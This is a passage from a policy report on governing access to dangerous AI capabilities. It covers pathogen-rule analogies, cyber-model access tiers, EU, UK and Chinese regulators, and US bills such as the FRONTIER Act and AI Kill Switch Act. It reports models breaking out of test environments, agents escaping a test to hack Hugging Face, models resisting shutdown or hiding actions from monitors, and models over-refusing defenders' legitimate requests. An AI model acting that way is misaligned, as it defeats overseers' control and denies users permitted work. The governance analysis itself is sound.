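Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on possible biological weapons grew quickly after 2001. New money pays for buildings and equipment first and produces papers years later, so the cost per paper would have risen for a while even without new rules. *Klebsiella* research is a poor control for this unless its funding grew similarly. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research scientists were doing or the rising price of laboratory animals.

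According to the study, new scientists entered the field but many did not stay, a pattern not seen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

Paperwork and delays help to explain the costs. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that every researcher she spoke to complained of the paperwork, which included recording exact volumes even when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she waited about a month for access to a top-security laboratory in 1998, whereas a newcomer in 2010 waited six to nine months just to begin training. The Army adds its own requirements, so civilian laboratories may be faster.

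Scientists objected much less to the check on individuals. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these germs, and they rated the FBI's check the most effective part of the rules. This is encouraging for AI, because the paperwork they resented most would largely disappear. A hosted model has no vials to count, and the developer's computers can record each request automatically.

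### Thomas Butler and the fear of prosecution

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. FBI agents arrived in large numbers. Butler signed a statement saying that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the other charges about plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence, and the other 44 concerned money from research contracts. He received a two-year prison sentence.

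Many scientists saw the case as a warning. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that prominent biologists were afraid, and described another early case, in which a student named Tomas Foral kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. According to Morse, more than one well-known scientist publicly gave up work on the listed germs rather than meet the new requirements, and many researchers in the later survey worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

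There is good evidence that scientists were afraid, but only weak evidence that fear changed what they studied, and hardly any of that concerns Butler. His arrest came within weeks of the new rules on possession and in the middle of the funding boom, so nobody can separate the effects of the three. New researchers also entered the field, which counts against a general flight from it. Laboratories went on to file those 727 reports, even though Butler had reported the missing vials himself and his arrest might have taught colleagues to keep quiet about losses. Nobody knows how many incidents the laboratories left out.

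### Who can use the strongest cyber models

At first, Anthropic chose its own users. In April 2026 it judged Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for wide release. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 40.

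Two months later, the Commerce Department was choosing who got access. The letter of 26 June that partly reopened Mythos 5 listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor also reports that American officials had objected to an earlier partner they considered too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted at the time that the names of the listed organisations had not been made public.

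There are no public criteria either. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published the eligibility rules. Her opinion piece gives no source for the number, but the figure is consistent with Semafor's report of the letter. She calls the list an industrial policy without accountability.

Executive Order 14409 comes closest to a public standard. In the Federal Register version, developers and the government choose trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Almost any large bank, utility or software company could claim to serve that purpose. The order doesn't specify which official chooses for the government or what happens if the developer disagrees, and it gives rejected organisations no way to ask for reasons.

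### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI lets users apply. It began checking the identities of cybersecurity users in February 2026 and reorganised the scheme in August under the name Daybreak. By then, AI models were refusing legitimate requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's current description.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
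| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malicious software |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and a specialised cyber model, for authorised test attacks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | A newer specialised cyber model |

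An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, own a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Unlike the government, OpenAI publishes its criteria, but they are vague. The last criterion may also favour large security companies over a hospital that defends only its own network.

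Rejected applicants learn very little about why they failed. OpenAI's troubleshooting page says that support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or give details of the checks, though some applicants are allowed to try again. In an earlier forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a man who said he was a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had rejected him although he had passed its identity check. He said Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved him at once. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals. He blamed a software fault, but without a reason for the rejection, neither he nor the person answering him could find out whether he was right.

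### One researcher at a small hospital

Suppose a security researcher from India works at a small hospital in Kansas on a temporary visa. She wants to use a model to search for flaws in the pumps that deliver drugs to patients. Whether she gets access depends on how the gatekeeper sorts applicants.

Sorting by nationality, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June, would exclude her. Becoming a permanent resident would not change her skills or intentions, but she would then probably qualify, because export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens. The pathogen rules use nationality more narrowly, and would admit her but exclude an Iranian colleague with the same visa. A narrow rule like this makes some sense where a foreign government might pressure a researcher's family, but it still excludes many harmless people.

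If the gatekeeper admits people by institution, her access depends on her employer. Under the letter of 26 June, which covered foreign employees, she could have used Mythos 5 at a listed hospital but not at an unlisted one. Admitting institutions is quick because one decision covers many people, and a careless institution can lose its access. But this approach suits employers that already have a security department. Her hospital would have to decide which staff needed the model and supervise them, and she might be the only person available to do it.

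Her profession is hard to use for vetting. A state board can take away a doctor's licence, so a pharmacist can give the licence some weight. Security researchers in the United States have no such licence. They can earn private certificates, but many good researchers never bother, and a certificate doesn't show that its holder is honest. Her job title may not identify her as a security researcher either, since it may just be "systems administrator".

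She could instead state her purpose. By itself this proves almost nothing, as Harris's letterhead showed, but it becomes useful when the gatekeeper ties the stated purpose to something that can be checked. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The hospital could confirm that it owns the pumps and has asked her to test them, and the developer could look for requests aimed at anything else. The limit would sometimes hinder her work. If she traced a flaw to the pump manufacturer's own servers, she would need the manufacturer's permission to continue.

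An individual check would probably clear her if it looked for specific facts like those in the pathogen rules. But the FBI may know little about her life in India, and a clean record doesn't show what she will do next year. Under OpenAI's scheme, she could apply for Blue by herself and get help analysing the pumps' software. She would need Red to get help with a working attack that proved a flaw was serious, and the hospital would have to apply for that.

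None of these methods is good enough alone. Checking her institution, her purpose and her own record would serve her best, because the hospital can confirm what she is doing and the check on her record can catch a known criminal who has found a job there. The gatekeeper should require all three only for the most dangerous capabilities. For weaker ones, an identity check and a log of her requests should be enough, without her employer's help.

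### Dividing the work of vetting

The pathogen program gives each part of the vetting to whoever knows most about it. The laboratory knows who needs the pathogens, the FBI has the criminal records, and the CDC understands the science. The same division would work for AI models, with the developer added because it can see how people use them.

Developers can reasonably make the final decision on applicants for tiers like Blue, where a mistake does limited damage and a government office would struggle with the number of applicants. However, developers have a commercial interest in whom they admit. OpenAI states that a purchase does not guarantee access, but no outsider checks that it keeps to this. Developers also can't search the government's intelligence on foreign hackers. A public body with its own technical staff should therefore decide who is admitted to the most dangerous tier.

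The body that decides who gets access should leave the records check to the FBI, as the CDC does. In 1996, Congress required that the CDC's rules keep dangerous germs available for legitimate work, and a law on AI access could give that body a similar instruction.

### Favouritism and how to limit it

Early access to a strong cyber model is worth money. A bank that has it can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a security company can sell discoveries its rivals couldn't make. Officials could use access to reward friends. They could also show favouritism unintentionally, because officials who have to name 100 institutions in two weeks will mostly think of the ones they already deal with. De Mooy expects smaller firms, independent researchers and civil society groups to lose out because they lack the standing to negotiate.

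Written criteria would help most. Publishing the eight disqualifying facts in the pathogen rules has not made the rules much easier to evade, because a person can't easily hide a conviction from the FBI. Criteria for AI access should likewise rest on facts that are hard to fake, such as whether the applicant runs a hospital or a water system. Officials can still keep secret the signs that make them suspect a particular applicant.

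Anyone who is refused should also get a reason. De Mooy wants developers to get a written explanation when the government restricts a model, with only narrow deletions for national security. Users need the same, partly because some refusals will be mistakes. OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some Blue users' access, and they had to apply again.

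De Mooy would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, but it would be reckless to admit an unchecked stranger because an official was slow. The agencies running the pathogen program compromised in November 2003. While the FBI finished its checks, they gave provisional access to people whose paperwork had arrived by a fixed date, according to a notice in the Federal Register. An AI gatekeeper could give applicants whose checks are late a lower tier of access until the checks are done, and watch their requests more closely. It could also publish how often it is late. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program sent laboratories 88% of its 164 inspection reports within its target of 30 business days.

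Congress could handle appeals against the government's refusals as the pathogen rules do, by letting a judge see secret evidence in private. A company's refusals are harder to challenge in court, since a business can usually choose its customers, but the company could let an outside reviewer reverse them.

All these remedies take time, which small organisations can least spare. OpenAI's form *Apply for Daybreak access credits* lets nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure ask for subsidised use. The subsidy lowers the price of the model but doesn't reduce the hours that the Kansas researcher would spend on the application. The gatekeeper should therefore publish how many organisations of each type and size have applied, been admitted and been refused, so that anyone can see whether small hospitals are applying and getting in. It needn't name the organisations, since a public list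 might attract attackers.

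## Where do the EU, the UK and China place the power?

American agencies can decide who uses Mythos 5 because the company that makes it is American. Most other governments depend on models from companies they can't command. The European Union has still given a market regulator power over such models. China relies on the agency that censors its internet. Britain has an institute that tests models but lets the developer decide who gets access.

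| Question | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The company, then the internet regulator |
| Who decides? | The European Commission, usually after launch | The developer | The Cyberspace Administration, before a public launch |
| What can it order? | Information, access for tests, repairs, withdrawal, fines | Nothing | Changes, refusal, suspension |
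| Who can appeal? | The developer, to the EU's courts | Nobody, since there is no order to appeal | The company, at least on paper |

### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, which treats AI as a product and covers any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the office generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The developer of such a model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the office, test the model, reduce its risks, protect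 it from theft and report serious incidents.

A developer that has met these duties may launch without waiting for the office's approval, so the office will usually act against a dangerous model only after Europeans have started using it. It has had four powers to do so since 2 August 2026.

1. **Information requests.** The office can require documents and explanations by a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts, and the developer must give them access. It can also investigate a risk to the whole EU, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.
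3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** The limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

Open-weight models get little special treatment. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some open models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk are not. The Commission could stop European companies from selling services built on a recalled open-weight model, but it could not delete the copies.

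So far the office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, in two batches, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One batch, which reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers, covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. Arab48 reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers about safety from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but it probably confused the two batches. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that a company broke the law.

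The safety questions followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments, so it got the legal power to test models before those environments were ready. The AI Office was also adding 38 staff when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

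A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision or reduce a fine. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, and employees can report violations anonymously. But the office's complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) points out.

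The AI Office has no authority over national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can withdraw a model that endangers the public, but it can't tell the French intelligence service which models to use or make it share what it knows about hackers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps governments coordinate but does not spy. European testers therefore don't face the NSA's conflict between attack and defence, but they also lack much of its knowledge of what attackers want.

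A product law is also hard to apply to products that a company doesn't sell in Europe. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September for American organisations only, so the AI Office would probably have had trouble demanding access to it. Anyone who stole the model could still use it against European networks.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sat in Britain's science and technology department from its creation in 2023 until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

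AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). If AISI finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it can't delay the launch.

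The institute's influence comes partly from its connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, that helps British organisations defend their networks. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. In October 2026 the government told the institute and the NCSC to work with the culture and digital department on how to contain AI agents that get out of control. The institute, a civilian tester, can thus draw on GCHQ's knowledge without GCHQ deciding which models the public may use. But GCHQ also attacks foreign networks, so it may not share everything it knows.

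AISI also has far more money than CAISI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also gives CAISI's budget as one-eighth of AISI's, but that ratio leaves out CAISI's loan. Transformer includes the loan and says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both ratios imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year, and AISI itself has given a figure of about £66 million, or roughly $88 million.

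The institute seems to get results with it. Transformer notes that published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately.

Britain has no AI regulator, and proposals for one have made little progress. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "superintelligence", which it defines as AI able to seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is unlikely to progress without government support, and reports that ministers also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for models.

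Narayan has said he would legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. In October he promised to look at reporting rules for serious AI incidents in a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the hospitals and utilities that are attacked.

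On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on human control and independent checks of AI development. He cited a letter in which the institute said current safety techniques were seriously limited (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The G20 leaders won't meet to sign an agreement until November 2027.

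### China's filing system

Unlike the EU and the UK, China requires companies to pass a government check before they launch certain AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. The check, known as filing, covers those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, runs it.

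1. The company assesses its training data, its model and the model's answers against a technical standard.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials question the model themselves and may send it back for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If the service passes, it goes on a public list.

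A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list can use a simpler registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing. Despite its name, the filing works like a licence in practice, because a company that launches without it risks an order to suspend the service.

The standard is mostly about content. The version published in 2024, which has since become the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to subvert the state. Other risks include discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and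 history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

Such percentages suit a regulator that wants to keep unwelcome opinions rare, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. The 2024 standard tells companies to watch for models that could help people write malicious software or make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either. In July, CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, which is consistent with this gap.

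The Measures also leave a gap for open-weight models. They do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and publishing a model's weights is not in itself a public service. Moonshot AI must file a chatbot it runs for Chinese users, and so must another company that offers them the same model, unless the simpler registration is enough. But a programmer in Toronto can download the weights without the CAC assessing what he does with them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order did nearly the opposite, restricting only foreigners.

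The gap is large because many people abroad use Chinese models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 these models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Beijing could still stop a release through export rules or informal pressure, and outsiders might never hear of it.

Under China's general law on administrative decisions, a rejected company can ask the CAC to reconsider and can then go to court. But it has good reasons not to sue, because the CAC is also an office of the Communist Party and will review the company's next product.

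### When the allies lost access

Britain and the EU learned in June 2026 how much they depended on Washington. G7 leaders met in France days after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that if the United States "from one day ...", this would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

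India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need advanced models to protect their own infrastructure, according to 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*. The European Commission said security measures should not discriminate against partners. The French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said in Public Sénat's *Anthropic : la « guerre de l’IA » est-elle déclarée ?* that Europeans were discovering that they decide nothing.

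The G7 leaders discussed guaranteeing access for "trusted partners" among friendly governments and companies, even during future restrictions (Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026)). That discussion did not protect Britain's access in September. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. Politico reported around 22 September, when Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models launched, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

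Testing in the United States first could help security by giving the American government time to repair its own networks. But AISI had been finding weaknesses that developers then published, so the delay also deprived developers of a capable tester. British officials had a practical reason to worry too, because they had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

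The White House reversed its position in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute has resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government had stopped the tests by asking the companies, and could presumably do so again.

The EU waited longer than the UK for access to Anthropic's models and got less of it. In May, the British institute was the only European authority that had been able to test Mythos, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic offered ENISA access late that month, but talks about what the agency could do with the model dragged on, and the June order complicated them. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but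 would not get Mythos 5.1 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA is also testing GPT-6 Astra.

The AI Office's power to demand access for an evaluation had been in force for more than a month by then, but the EU got the model through negotiation. A demand might not have worked anyway. If the Commission had demanded a model that the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to share, the company would have had to break either EU or US rules, and most of its staff and computers are within the US government's reach.

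### How much does placement explain?

The difference between the AI Office and AISI comes mainly from law. Parliament could give AISI the power to suspend a model without moving the institute to another part of government. When AISI did move, from a science department to the centre of government, it gained no new power over developers, and within weeks it lost access to Mythos 5.1. The transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 also changed little until officials changed the rules.

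Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release, so AISI's larger budget helps to explain why it does better. The British institute's link to the prime minister also contributes, but comparing only two institutes can't show how much each advantage matters.

A government's access to AI models depends most on whether their developers are domestic. The CAC can test a Chinese model before launch without asking the US government. Britain's position is less clear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and AISI could test Gemini 4 Argon and other models only after the White House relented. A country that builds its own model may still depend on the United States or China. National Law Review reports that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that many "sovereign" models elsewhere start from American or Chinese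 ones.

The choice of agency has a clearer effect on what officials look for. China's censor, the CAC, measures political answers precisely but hardly measures biological danger. The EU's market regulator sent most of its first requests to companies that had not described their training data, which is largely a copyright matter. But the laws also required these agencies to consider content and copyright, and governments probably chose them because they already cared about those issues. The CAC can already keep chatbots from the Chinese public, but if Beijing came to fear an engineered virus more than subversion, the agency would have to find biologists to identify which chatbots to block.

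## Which agency would the proposals in Congress choose?

The Commerce Department closed Fable 5 under an export law, and the NSA reviews new models under an order that developers don't have to follow. Members of Congress have proposed laws specifically to control access to dangerous AI capabilities, but they disagree about who should enforce them. Different bills and outlines would give the job to the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the Energy Department, the NSA or new agencies.

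None of the proposals had passed either chamber by early December 2026. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. They will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

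### Commerce: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write safety rules, register large developers and receive reports of serious incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

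Developers could launch a new model without prior approval, but they would have to publish a report on it by launch day. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

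These evaluators would depend on the developers that hire them, much as Boeing's certification staff depended on Boeing. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence. But the bill would protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

The Secretary could use a four-stage procedure to suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control.

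1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence but may choose the hearing officer.
3. **Final order.** A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
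4. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The weakest part is the delay before the fourth stage. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except in a constitutional challenge to the law itself. The Secretary could therefore close a model for six weeks and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. For comparison, the June closure of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. The Secretary would have to send a provisional order to four congressional committees within three days, but would not have to publish it.

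The Secretary could also avoid technical scrutiny. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary would have to apply the department's test methods only if the department had published them. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, the department's existing testing centre. The sponsors' June draft would have established CAISI in law to write voluntary guidelines, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. On 25 June, a House committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

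An order could apply to particular people or uses, so the Secretary could decide who may use a model, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5. The bill sets no criteria for that decision.

The bill would bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the NSA or Homeland Security from issuing a competing order on that ground. It might not have stopped Lutnick's June letter, because he cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. A Secretary who couldn't prove an imminent catastrophe might use export law again.

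The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives no reason for choosing Commerce. The obvious reason is that CAISI is already part of the department and knows the developers. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

The main objection to Commerce is its duty to promote the companies it would restrict. The bill does little to resolve this conflict, because the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could reject the Under Secretary's advice.

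The department would also have to set up the office quickly and with few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the only basis for the new office is a single line in the bill's definitions, although its required rules and reporting channels are due within 180 days. The bill funds the office only through fees to cover the cost of registration. The Justice Department had about as long to write its research rules under the HALT Fentanyl Act and missed the deadline by months, even though it already had staff.

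Another gap is the lack of protection for the people most likely to notice a danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer could report an incident to the Under Secretary and then lose her job.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

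On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would allow stricter state laws, whereas the July version would stop states from adding duties for developers in the areas it covers. She had not released the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They also report, from the same source, that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

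### Commerce with a judge's permission: Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would also choose Commerce, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger that justifies a halt must be foreseeable and near, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It must also threaten harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

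Outside evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. Anthropic based the draft on an earlier framework, which covered developers of very large models only if they had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms. Commerce suspended access to its models without going to court, and the Pentagon is trying to keep it out of military supply chains. Under the draft, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge before suspending Fable 5 on safety grounds. But the rule could still be a good one, because it would protect every developer covered by the law, including Anthropic's competitors, and would close the gap that allows a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act to go unreviewed.

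Going to a judge need not delay officials long in an emergency, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. A more serious problem is that judges have no testers of their own, so a judge who had to decide overnight might trust whichever side had the more confident experts. Baker Botts mentions no deadline for the judge's decision and no penalty for disobeying it.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI is trying to shape the law. It published its own proposal for a federal framework in June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

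### Homeland Security: the AI Kill Switch Act

Also on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary would act through "the Director", which must mean the director of CISA, because the bill amends the part of the law that governs that agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

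The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unexpectedly causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The response must be proportionate, so it could range from blocking some accounts to shutting the system down. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

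A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime. This is a much quicker route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act offers.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever it found some might stop looking. But the exclusion may also apply to the incident that prompted the bill. In July, AI agents using OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*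 (2026) notes that the breach began inside the test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders.

A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs by the time they attacked the website. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the argument might fail. The sponsors could settle this by saying that the exclusion ends when a model affects anyone outside the test.

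The revenue threshold is also unclear. To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the biggest companies qualify. If it means each model separately, a model launched this year would not be covered because it earned nothing last year.

Rep. Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". CISA is a reasonable choice for some of these incidents because it helps hospitals and utilities that a shutdown would affect, and the bill requires officials to consider that disruption when they write the rules. But CISA knows little about biological weapons, and it would need engineers who understand how advanced models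 behave.

The main objection is that officials could not act on a test result, however alarming, until something had gone wrong outside a test. The bill suits accidents better than weapons, because a company can shut down a malfunctioning system after it first causes damage, but nobody can recall a virus once it has been released.

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its prospects may improve in January, when Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. He wants it passed before then.

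### Energy: testing by the nuclear laboratories

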